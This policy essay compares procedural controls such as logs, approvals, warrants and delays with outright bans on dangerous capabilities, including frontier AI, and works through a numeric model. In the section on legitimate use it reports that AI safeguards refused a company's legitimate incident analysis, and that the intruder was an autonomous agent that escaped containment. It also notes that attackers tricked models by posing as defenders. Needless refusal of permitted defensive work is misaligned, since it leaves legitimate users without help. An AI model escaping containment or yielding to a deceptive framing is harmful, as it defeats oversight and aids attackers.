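# Procedural Friction or Prohibition: Warrants, Approvals, Logs and Delays as Controls on Dangerous Capabilities

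## What procedural friction is and how it differs from prohibition

Procedural friction is a required step that makes a lawful use of a capability slower, more expensive or more visible without forbidding it. Governments and companies require such steps for capabilities they consider both useful and dangerous, such as wiretaps, guns, police databases and, more recently, the most capable AI models. A prohibition, by contrast, forbids a use to everyone it covers and offers no procedure for getting permission.

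Suppose an agency holds a database of private messages, and an analyst there wants to read everything that one person has written. If use is unrestricted, the analyst types a name and reads. The agency could add an audit log, which records who used the database, when and for what stated reason, so that someone can check. The log doesn't slow the search or stop a bad one. A stricter rule requires sign-off, which means the analyst must explain the case to a second person in the agency, such as a supervisor, and wait for approval. A warrant is stricter still, because a judge or other official outside the agency must permit the specific act in advance. Under a ban, the analyst may not search at all, however good the reason, and nobody can grant an exception.

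Logs, sign-offs, warrants and delays are all forms of friction. Each creates a gate, the point at which a user must satisfy a procedure before getting the capability. A log may require very little, perhaps only typing a reason into a box. A delay needs no separate rule, since the agency could add a day's wait to any of the other procedures. Logs and delays let through anyone willing to put up with them, whereas a supervisor or judge can refuse a request, which in effect prohibits the capability in that case.

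AI companies face the same range of choices over frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These models' skills in hacking and biology are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The ability to find a flaw in a program, for example, helps both an engineer who wants to fix it and a thief who wants to break in. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists dual-use capabilities among the typical features of a frontier system.

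### Friction and its neighbours

A licence is permission from an authority for an activity that the law otherwise forbids. A warrant covers one search, but a licence usually covers a line of activity, such as selling a drug. Carpenter and Ezell's model case is the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a company to test a new medicine and then uses the test data to decide whether the company may sell it. They point out that most of the cost lies in the experiments, not the decision. Because the regulator's standard for a launch is probably higher than the company's own, the licence requirement leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, long before they apply for approval.

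Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, uses speeding to show how punishment after the fact differs from prevention. A speed limit leaves the driver able to speed but deters through the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the chance of conviction times the penalty. A driver in enough of a hurry may decide to risk it. A limiter in the car's computer that caps the speed at 100 miles an hour prevents the driver from going faster. Procedural friction falls between the two, because people can still break the rule but the burden comes before the use. Logging fits this description less well. It adds almost no work for the analyst at the moment of the search, and it deters mainly by raising the chance of detection. If nobody reads the log, that chance doesn't rise.

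The speed limiter is a technical barrier, like a fence or encryption. Such barriers work without anyone running them, and they stop everyone who lacks the means to get past, whatever their reasons. A procedure needs somebody to run it, and that person can take reasons into account. The two are often combined. For example, a database can refuse to run a query until a supervisor has entered an approval, so the software enforces a decision made through the procedure.

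Taxes also discourage use by raising its cost. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) compares two ways to stop spam: charging a fee for every email, and requiring the sender's computer to solve a laborious puzzle first. Both would deter bulk senders and barely affect anyone else. The fee would raise money, while the puzzle only uses electricity, but collecting the fee would require routing all email through a central office, which email does not have. Procedural friction is often wasteful like the puzzle, but it can also extract things that no tax collects, such as a name, a stated reason or a second opinion.

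The boundary between procedural friction and ordinary red tape is unclear. Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, reports that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015. To the person filling in a form, a step that guards against a danger looks the same as one left over from a forgotten reorganisation. Stated purpose is a poor way to distinguish them, because officials can always supply a purpose afterwards. A better test is to ask what harm would increase if the step were removed. If nobody can name one, the step is red tape, whatever its stated purpose.

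### Where the line blurs

The definitions above sort rules by their form, but a rule that is formally a procedure can work as a prohibition. If the judge in the database example granted only one application in a thousand, an analyst with a sound case would be little better off than under a ban. American voting law provides a real example. Sunstein recounts that officials used literacy tests for decades to keep African Americans from voting, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 outlawed the tests.

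Friction can also prevent some of what a ban would prevent, without anyone being refused. Several US states required women seeking an abortion to attend counselling, view an ultrasound, make repeated visits and wait. Sunstein cites an estimate that such burdens raised the cost of an abortion by 19 percent and cut the number of abortions by 13 to 15 percent. Until the Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, American courts decided whether burdens like these were lawful by asking whether they were "undue". Sunstein remarks on how elastic that standard was, which was probably unavoidable, since no particular number of visits turns a procedure into a prohibition.

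A ban that nobody enforces amounts to mild friction. Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Biden and then the Trump administration disregarded the law without consequence, as Mechanick (2026) complains in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*. An unenforced ban still leaves people with some legal risk and perhaps some embarrassment, but this friction is rather haphazard because it weighs most on those who are cautious about the law.

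Some rules combine prohibition and procedural friction. A statute can forbid a use in general but let an official permit exceptions, as the European Union's rule on live face recognition by police does. Whether to call this a ban with exceptions or a strict permit system is partly a matter of taste. It is more useful to know how often sound applications succeed, how long they take, and how often people who skip the procedure get away with it. Two rules that are alike in these respects will limit harm about equally well.

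### Where the idea came from

The theory began in welfare economics. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, asked how a government can help the needy when it cannot observe need directly. Part of their answer was the "ordeal", a burden that applicants must bear and that benefits nobody. If one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10, an ordeal that takes away 11 units leaves the first 89 ahead and the second 1 behind, so the second doesn't apply. Economists call it screening when a burden turns away some kinds of user more than others. Eyal and Herlitz, who write on the ethics of ordeals, give long waits, travel and form-filling in health care as everyday examples.

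The same paper shows that a restriction can leave even the honest applicant better off. Two people earn different wages, and the government wants to give money to the poorer one without tempting the richer one to work less and pose as poor. If the poorer person can choose how much to earn, the government can give him at most 1.25 without creating that temptation. If the scheme caps his earnings at 3.6, below the 4.375 he would otherwise choose, posing as poor becomes less attractive and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The larger payment more than makes up for the cap.

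In the example with the 11-unit ordeal, both applicants face the same burden and sort themselves by how much they want the money. In welfare, a strong wish for money is decent evidence of need, but that inference fails with a dangerous capability because a stalker may want to search the message database more than an investigator does. Nichols and Zeckhauser's stricter condition, that the restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for, does carry over. Having to give a checkable reason under one's own name might meet that condition, but an hour's wait does not obviously do so.

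Surden's work on privacy law describes friction that protected people although nobody had designed it. American court files are public and full of social security numbers and financial details. For a long time this did little harm, because finding one person's details meant travelling to a records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through perhaps thousands of pages. Then courts put searchable records online, and the protection vanished although no legislature had repealed anything. Surden calls such accidental obstacles "latent structural constraints", and he advises lawmakers to look for them before a technology that removes them spreads, so that they can deliberately decide whether to replace them with a law. Such a law can be narrower than the obstacle it replaces, which in this case also hindered plenty of harmless research.

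Ohm and Frankle took up that invitation and asked how to restore a lost obstacle deliberately. They had noticed that engineers were already doing this. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. A locked iPhone makes its user wait after repeated wrong passcodes, fifteen minutes at the seventh or eighth guess and an hour at the ninth. A forgetful owner can tolerate these waits, but they make it impractical for a thief to try every combination. Ohm and Frankle call a system desirably inefficient when it solves a basic problem wastefully in order to solve a related one that involves a human value such as fairness or trust.

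They conclude that a rule can work as a "policy dial" for regulators, whereas a ban is either on or off. Their main example is a compulsory delay of about four minutes on any service that identifies strangers from photographs. The delay would stop a man on the street from learning a passing child's name in time to use it, but someone sorting holiday pictures would hardly notice. They concede that four minutes would be too short if the man were watching a child play in a park, and suggest that the regulator could then lengthen the delay. The face-recognition delay is a thought experiment, whereas the cable and the phone lock are working systems. The dial also describes some kinds of friction better than others. A waiting time can be any length, but a judge either grants or refuses an application, so a legislature would instead adjust the standard of proof.

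Sunstein's essay is sceptical of procedural friction. The economist Richard Thaler had coined the word "sludge" for friction that gets in people's way when they try to do something, and Sunstein tried to measure its cost. At $20 an hour, the time spent on federal paperwork in 2015 comes to $195.6 billion. He grants five possible justifications: sludge can keep ineligible people out of a programme, slow down rash decisions, protect privacy, direct benefits to those who most need them, and gather useful data. Most of these, he concludes, are far more attractive in principle than in practice. The word's meaning remains unsettled, because Sunstein allows for good sludge as well as bad, while others, as the survey *What is sludge?* notes, use the term only for friction that hinders beneficial actions.

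The central difficulty, as Sunstein and Gosset (2020) describe it in *Optimal Sludge?*, is that the same paperwork screens out both people who do not qualify and people who do, so somebody has to decide how many eligible people to turn away in order to keep ineligible people out. They think much plausibly depends on how many people are in each group. That seems a reasonable place to start for welfare payments, but a headcount is a poor guide for dangerous capabilities. One wrongful admission can do more damage than a great many wrongful refusals, or much less if the capability turns out to be less dangerous than people feared.

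### The quarrel over procedure

Americans are now arguing about whether procedure restrains abuse of power or merely stops useful work. Most of the argument concerns the procedures that bind government agencies, but the same question applies to any procedural control. Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, defines proceduralism as the full set of formal legal obstacles that an agency must get past to act, and argues that American lawyers have far too much faith in it. His best evidence is a 2017 proposal by Republicans in Congress to make agencies hold oral hearings, with cross-examination, before issuing major rules. Bagley thinks its purpose was to reduce the number of rules, and Democrats mostly opposed it because they said it would cripple regulation. He asks why, if more procedure so plainly serves one side, the other side does not try to remove some of what already exists.

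Bagley accepts that procedure can help make agencies legitimate and keep industries from capturing them, which are the usual arguments for it. But he thinks it helps less directly than lawyers assume, and that it can make agencies less legitimate and easier to capture. He also argues that no level of procedure is neutral, because slowing government down helps whoever benefits from the status quo. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, who want a government able to build things, have embraced his argument.

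A person can want more friction in one place and less in another. In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) ask for laws that would build "beneficial friction" into digital systems, but they also deplore the "process paralysis" of the regulators who would have to write the rules. They cite a government study in which rules took about four years to complete on average, and one took nearly fourteen.

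Mechanick tries to identify which procedures are worth keeping. He argues that the US executive has too much procedure in some areas and too little in others. Since the 1960s Congress has passed statutes requiring extra studies and consultation, which slow everything down but prevent very little abuse. He knows of only one case in Trump's second term in which one of these statutes held back an alleged abuse. A federal rule to make subscriptions easy to cancel took more than five years, and then a court struck it down because the agency had missed an early analytical step. The older Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 provides most of the protection, because it lets people whom the government has harmed challenge an arbitrary decision in court. When the Trump administration tried to halt a wind farm that was already 80 percent complete, a judge blocked the order within a month. Supreme Court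 rulings in the early 1990s left presidential decisions and discretionary spending largely outside the act, and Mechanick finds much of the recent abuse in those areas.

This is a collection of cases by someone proposing a reform, and nobody has run the comparison systematically. Still, the distinction between a step that lets someone contest a decision and a step that only adds paperwork is useful for dangerous capabilities, though it applies imperfectly. The wind farm's developer knew at once what the government had done and had good reason to sue. A person whose private messages an analyst has read will usually never find out, so any protection the procedure gives has to come from the supervisor, the judge or whoever reads the log.

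## The argument for friction over a ban, premise by premise

A government or company that puts a procedure around a dangerous capability could usually have forbidden it instead. The argument for choosing the procedure has five premises:

1. Legitimate use of the capability is valuable.
2. The procedure deters harmful users more than legitimate ones.
3. Few of the people it turns away get the capability elsewhere.
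4. The procedure keeps its force over time.
5. The harm that still gets through is bearable.

Each premise faces a serious objection, but an objection to friction does not always favour a ban. For example, if everyone who is refused approval can find another supplier, a ban will fail too.

### The value of legitimate use

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. To find out what the intruder had done, the company asked leading commercial AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it outside its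 developer's control, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

Soni and Singh of Reuters (2026) reported that the intruder was an autonomous agent, built with OpenAI technology, that had escaped containment. OpenAI already had a scheme that gave verified defenders more access, but Hugging Face was not in it, so Hugging Face faced what amounted to a ban during the emergency. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to the scheme by 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account. Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

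Hindering legitimate use also hurts people who never asked for access. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that if academics cannot use the most advanced models, society learns less about those models' limitations. The loss to others is probably larger in computer security, because a flaw that one defender finds and reports no longer threatens anyone who installs the fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that limiting a model that is good at hacking to a small circle of users can reduce misuse, but that the benefit to defenders is then narrow and depends on the vendor's private choices.

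Some capabilities, however, have hardly any legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs. They would prefer such a capability not to exist. An access procedure for DeepNude would make no sense, because nobody would have an honest reason to apply.

Most capabilities are not like that, though this depends heavily on how narrowly they are described. Virology as a whole has enormous legitimate value, but very few honest researchers are interested in a method for making one particular virus spread more easily. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes dividing dangerous knowledge into components and controlling each according to its risk, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the precursors of weapons. If that works, a company could ban the worst components and control access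 to the rest through procedures. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into pieces that harmless work also needs, and dividing it more finely would not help in those cases.

### Who gives up at the gate

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that an ordeal works best when the people with the most to gain also suffer least from it. Their example was a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, would pay for her care only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but they thought the rule might still be sound on average, because most people who are that ill want to be in hospital anyway. Having to show a contract would similarly be a small burden for a professional security tester, who already has one with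 a client and can produce it in minutes, while an impostor would have to forge one.

Wybitul estimates that a one-time identity check would cost under $2 per person, and that even a crude gate requiring verification for every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85 percent of queries. Virologists would be affected more often than most users, since they presumably ask many of those questions. For the riskiest topics, Wybitul would require a biosafety certificate, but concedes that this could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue one.

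Procedures may even deter small legitimate users more than determined offenders. Frazier's *From Paralysis to Progress* argues that procedures favour whoever has the most time, money and interest. American zoning hearings, for example, draw homeowners but not the families who might have lived in the new housing. Frazier is writing against state laws that burden AI developers, and he expects small startups and public-interest projects to suffer most. Someone planning a serious crime is like the homeowner, with enough time and interest to see the procedure through. Another week of forms adds little to months of preparation, but it may lead a graduate student who wants to check one idea to give up.

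Research on welfare programmes shows that making it harder to apply can screen out the wrong people. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the effects of closing US Social Security Administration field offices that had helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10 percent and the number of recipients fell by 16 percent, so the closures disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified. The effect was largest among applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions. Crowding at neighbouring offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys, which suggests that understaffing an approval office may do more harm than locating it far from applicants.

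The results of an experiment with SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, were closer to what the theory of ordeals predicts. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) found that 6 percent of a control group enrolled within nine months, compared with 11 percent of people who received information and 18 percent of those who also received help with applying. Those who enrolled because of the information or help were less sick and received smaller benefits than those who enrolled without it, so the ordinary paperwork had apparently been keeping out the less needy. Either result is possible in theory. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting* explains that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's well-being more.

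Welfare applicants are very different from hackers and poisoners, so these percentages do not carry over, but they do make it unwise to rely on effort alone as a screen. Checking who someone is and why they are asking is more promising, because it mainly threatens people with something to hide, provided that somebody verifies the answers. Soni and Singh report that in recent AI-enabled breaches, attackers tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defense.

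### Getting the capability elsewhere

Displacement is the share of users refused access to a capability who get it, or a substitute, another way. Hugging Face was one such user. Attackers can switch as easily because GLM-5.2 matched leading US models in two firms' cybersecurity tests and its users can remove its safety controls, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

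Sometimes a misuser can build a substitute for a restricted tool. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 changed MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Running on an old MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins within a few hours, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had created MegaSyn from public data and software, so restricting access to it would not have stopped anyone with similar skills. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can do harm is still worthwhile, even if some train their own models. This is a good reply where the main worry is unskilled misusers, but it is weaker where a single trained chemist is enough.

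A ban suffers from displacement just as a procedure does. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. He thinks the US government could not have kept this secret by banning research in nuclear physics, because physicists shut out of their field would have guessed the reason, some of them would have told colleagues, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently.

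A ban also sends honest users to the alternative suppliers, or leaves them without the capability while attackers use those suppliers. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant whom Soni and Singh quote, calls this an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders.

### Whether the procedure lasts

Erosion is the weakening of a procedure over time while its formal rules stay in place. Gates are prone to it because people keep applying, so reviewers get used to saying yes and applicants learn which answers succeed. Anderljung and Hazell observe that controls on misuse often work best when few people know the details, which is why tax authorities do not explain exactly how they detect fraud. But whoever runs a permit system has to tell applicants what to submit. Frazier writes that governments often lack the money and expertise to run the procedures they create, and cites California's struggle to get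 its privacy agency fully working.

A ban requires fewer decisions because nobody applies for permission, and this may be its greatest practical advantage. But officials still have to enforce it, and they can lose interest in that too, as they did with the law against TikTok.

### When one success is too many

The most serious objection to friction is the catastrophic-harm objection. If a single successful misuse could kill millions of people, a control that stops nine out of ten misusers may not be nearly good enough.

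Bostrom argues that any large population contains an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them greatly, and he finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. Audit logs work mainly by deterrence, which Bostrom thinks would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

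Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from a technology of this kind by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent. His reason is that nobody knows in advance how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, halving would prevent the devastation in only about 5 to 10 percent of cases. Bostrom is discussing attempts to change people's motives, but the same arithmetic applies to a gate that turns half of them away.

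Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss adds to the expected harm, and politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. These are good reasons to restrict a capability sooner and more tightly than seems natural, but they do not settle whether the restriction should be a ban.

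A ban does not solve Bostrom's problem either. People who are willing to die to destroy a city will not obey a statute, so a ban helps only if it physically keeps the capability from them. For the hardest cases, Bostrom sees no general protection short of surveillance thorough enough for the state to intercept people while they are still preparing. He is more hopeful about restricting access when a technology is new and still requires rare equipment and training. If only specialists in certain laboratories could use it, closer vetting of applicants for those jobs could make a real difference for a few years, and other defences might be ready by then. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, instead of anyone being able to buy a synthesis machine.

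### A model of the choice

A small model helps show how the premises interact. Suppose a share s of some group passes the gate, and a share r of the rest gets the capability by another route, so r measures displacement. The share of the group that ends up with the capability is then s + (1 − s)r. A ban lets nobody through the gate, so s is 0 and that share is r.

In an invented example, each legitimate user gains 1 unit of benefit from the capability, each casual misuser does 10 units of harm, and each determined misuser does H units, where H could be any number.

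| Group | Number | s under friction | r under either regime | Share with the capability under friction | Share with the capability under a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Casual misusers | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Determined misusers | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Under friction, legitimate users gain 9,000 units. Thirty-eight casual misusers also get the capability and do 380 units of harm in total, while an average of 7.5 determined misusers get it and do H units each, so the net result is 8,620 − 7.5H. Under the ban, legitimate users gain nothing, 20 casual misusers do 200 units of harm in total, and 5 determined misusers still find another source and do H units each, so the net result is −200 − 5H. The ban is therefore better only if H exceeds 3,528.

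If access is worth $1,000 to a legitimate user, determined misusers, including those who fail, would have to do more than about $3.5 million of harm each on average to justify the ban. If only one in a thousand succeeds, the average success would have to do more than about $3.5 billion of harm. Petty fraud would do far less than this, but an engineered pandemic could do far more.

The threshold is high because the ban stops so few determined misusers. Five of the ten would have passed the gate, and half of those five have another source, so the ban stops 2.5. It also eliminates 9,000 units of legitimate benefit and prevents 180 units of casual harm, a net loss of 8,820 units, or 3,528 for each determined misuser it stops.

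If determined misusers have no other source, so that their r is 0, the ban stops all five who would have passed the gate, and the threshold falls to 1,764. This is the case for a company that has built something nobody else can copy. If determined misusers can all get the capability elsewhere, so that r is 1, the ban stops none of them and is never the better choice, however large H is. The danger is the same under the gate and the ban, but the ban also prevents the legitimate uses.

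Friction can also be better than a ban and still leave the world worse off than if the capability had never existed. In the example, friction's net result turns negative once H passes about 1,149. So defenders of friction who call the remaining harm bearable should mean bearable compared with what a ban would leave.

### What moves the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on who gets through the procedures, which is the subject of Frazier's complaint. If half of legitimate users give up, rather than a tenth, the threshold drops from 3,528 to 1,928. If determined misusers are patient enough that nine in ten get through, it drops to 1,960. If both happen, it drops to 1,071. The case for a ban is also stronger if honest users can find substitutes. If 30 percent of those turned away could find a good one, as Hugging Face did, a ban would harm legitimate users less, and the threshold would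 be 2,448.

Erosion can reverse the ranking. A gate that lets everyone through is the same as no restriction, which in the example nets 8,000 − 10H and beats the ban only while H is below 1,640. When H is between 1,640 and 3,528, a collapsed gate does worse than a ban, so choosing friction in that range makes sense only if somebody will keep the gate working.

Anderljung and Hazell propose a similar calculation, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which multiplies two ratios. The first compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of use. The second, targetedness, compares how much an intervention reduces misuse with how much it reduces use. (Their prose inverts the definition of targetedness, but their equation makes the meaning clear.) If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than the value of the use lost. However, this test compares an intervention only with doing nothing.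 With H at 2,000, doing nothing has a net value of −12,000, the ban −10,200 and friction −6,380. The ban passes the test, so a legislature that stopped there would miss friction, the better option.

In practice nobody can measure H. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers decisions where the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Sometimes finding the break-even point is enough to decide. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. Likewise, in the example, friction is better if experts agree that H is between 50 and 1,000, and the ban is better if they put it between 10,000 and a million. If their range runs from 50 to a million, the calculation doesn't show which is better.

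The maximin rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, seems to favour the ban when H is enormous, because the ban leaves 5 determined misusers with the capability rather than 7.5. Sunstein, following the philosopher John Rawls, thinks the rule makes most sense when the chooser cares little for gains above a safe minimum. He warns that it creates serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high costs or eliminate large benefits, so the rule is hard to justify where legitimate use is valuable. The ban in the example also doesn't guarantee a safe minimum, since the five misusers with another source can still cause the catastrophe.

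### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that running the gate is free. At Wybitul's price, identity checks for everyone in the example would cost about $20,000 at most, but having experts read each application would cost far more. Enforcing a ban also costs money, so only the difference between the two costs affects the threshold. The threshold falls by 400 for every 1,000 units that the gate costs more to run than the ban.

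A bigger omission is reviewer error. Reviewers do not know which group an applicant belongs to, so stricter review usually turns away more people from every group. A regulator therefore cannot simply choose to admit 90 percent of legitimate users and 10 percent of casual misusers, and a real gate may do much worse than the one in the example. Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement if a company offers it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, since legitimate users gain an option and the checks can be tough enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. But this replaces a ban with a gate, which adds no harm only if the adversaries who are not deterred cannot pass the checks or could have got the capability elsewhere. The headcounts are also guesses, and the threshold would halve if there were twenty determined misusers instead of ten.

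The example also uses the same r for both regimes. A government ban on producing a capability might shut down alternative suppliers as well as the main one. If it cut r for determined misusers from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold would fall to about 1,604. On the other hand, a misuser who passes a gate may leave a name and a record that help the police intervene in time, and the model does not count this benefit of friction.

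Finally, all these quantities change over time. As substitutes spread, r rises and the case for a ban weakens. H grows as the capability improves and shrinks as defences improve. A ban is therefore most likely to be justified early on, while only one developer has the capability. But in computer security, defenders also need the capability most at that stage, because the flaws it can find are still unfixed.

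## Warrants: permission from an outside judge

In the United States, police generally need a warrant from a judge to search a house or a phone, because the Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The judge usually hears only from the police, since warning the target would give them time to hide the evidence.

### The five steps and what they cost

The officer begins with an affidavit, a written statement under oath. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) describes the process in Utah, where officers apply online. The officer picks a template that supplies the routine language, then adds the facts of the case, their own qualifications, and the people, places and things to search. This takes some typing and exposes the officer to the risk of a perjury charge. The oath matters because a judge who sees only the affidavit has little chance of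 catching a lie. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, shot and killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to the paper, investigators later found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant, and the judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

The affidavit must show probable cause, which means roughly a reasonable belief that evidence of a crime will be in the place to be searched. Courts decline to put a number on this. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, the average answer was about 45 percent certainty, but individual answers ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Showing probable cause is often the step that takes an honest officer the most work, because the officer needs the facts before the search. An officer with only a hunch must first watch the house or find a witness.

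Next, an on-call judge reads the application and either approves it or refuses it with a reason. The officer has to wait and may have to start again. Some Utah officers said they reduced that risk by holding applications until a more favourable judge came on shift.

A warrant also limits the search. Police looking for a large stolen television may not open small drawers. Wiretaps are also limited to 30 days, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, and investigators who want more time must go back to the judge. Judges granted 1,242 extensions in 2025. In one California drug investigation, ten extensions allowed investigators to listen for 330 days.

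The last step is reporting back. In Utah the officer files a "return" listing what the search found. For wiretaps, the law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report each year how many applications judges granted and denied. A return takes the officer little work, but judges don't seem to learn much from it. None of the judges de Figueiredo and colleagues spoke to described any system that encouraged them to look at returns on warrants they had signed. A defendant can ask a court to exclude evidence from a bad search, but an older study of 7,500 cases in nine counties found that such requests succeeded in only 0.69 percent of cases. Even when a warrant turns out to be invalid, courts can admit the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

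Legal steps probably account for a small part of the cost of a wiretap. The average wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963 to install and monitor. Few agencies would spend that on a whim, so the expense may prevent some of the unjustified wiretaps that judges are credited with preventing.

### Three minutes in Utah

De Figueiredo and colleagues studied 33,465 warrant applications, nearly every one filed electronically in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020, from more than 3,200 officers. Utah's system records, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one in ten took about a minute or less. Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent eventually, or 90 and 97 percent if withdrawn applications are included. About seven in ten of the applications that were rejected or withdrawn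 the first time were later approved, and one officer submitted an application seventeen times.

When The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) published an earlier set of review times, Utah court officials offered innocent explanations for the quick reviews. A judge who has refused an application need only check the correction when it comes back, and several applications from one investigation may repeat the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations by excluding resubmissions and near-duplicates. They also ran separate checks without drunk-driving cases or boilerplate text. Most of the medians changed only slightly, and the researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

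Longer affidavits hardly took longer to review. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After adjustment for the judge's background, the district and the type of warrant, ten extra words did add about a second, but that is 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people scan a page for key words. Online filing doesn't explain the haste, since researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 recorded a median of two minutes and twelve seconds.

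Speed would matter less if the approvals were sound. The researchers read 231 approved applications chosen at random and thought most were justified, but several had weak grounds. In one, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people, but didn't explain what the DNA would show. The researchers also read 40 applications that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time raid without knocking. Another took 39 seconds to sign a warrant to seize a phone that it described as "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without saying whose it was.

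The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and methodological problems. The researchers concede that they don't know how many applications deserved approval. They could read only the successful ones, because the state does not keep refused applications for long.

### Two counts of the same court

The approval rate also depends on the stage at which applications are counted. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a federal court that meets in secret and rules on spying inside the United States. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that in 2025 the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance. The court approved all of them, eight with modifications.

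The court system's administrators counted 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. It therefore changed or refused 39 percent of applications by this count, compared with 3 percent by the count of final applications. The government must normally submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling, and it often amends or withdraws the draft when the court raises concerns. The administrators' count includes those changes, but the count of final applications mostly misses them. Neither count separates large cuts from small corrections, but the administrators' figures are hard to reconcile with the view that the court approves whatever it receives.

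The only figures for criminal wiretaps cover formal applications, which judges appear to approve almost automatically. Judges denied one application in 2005, when investigators completed 1,773 wiretaps, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2005*. In 2015 they denied none of 4,148, The Washington Times (2016) reported. By 2025 the number authorised had fallen to 1,735. These counts exclude any weak cases that a supervisor or prosecutor stopped before they reached a judge.

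Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally decides whether an intelligence agency should have a warrant, and a judicial commissioner must then approve that decision. The commissioner therefore refuses only warrants that the minister has already approved, so a low number of refusals could mean that the minister is strict or that the commissioner is lenient.

### What a 98 percent approval rate can mean

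The approval rate for warrants cannot alone show whether judges are preventing bad searches. Suppose police want to make 1,000 searches, 700 with good grounds and 300 without. If they apply for all 1,000 and a careless judge refuses 20 weak applications, the approval rate is 98 percent and 280 bad searches go ahead. If they instead expect a careful judge, they might file the 700 good applications and only 14 weak ones. The judge refuses all 14, so the approval rate is again 98 percent, but no bad searches go ahead.

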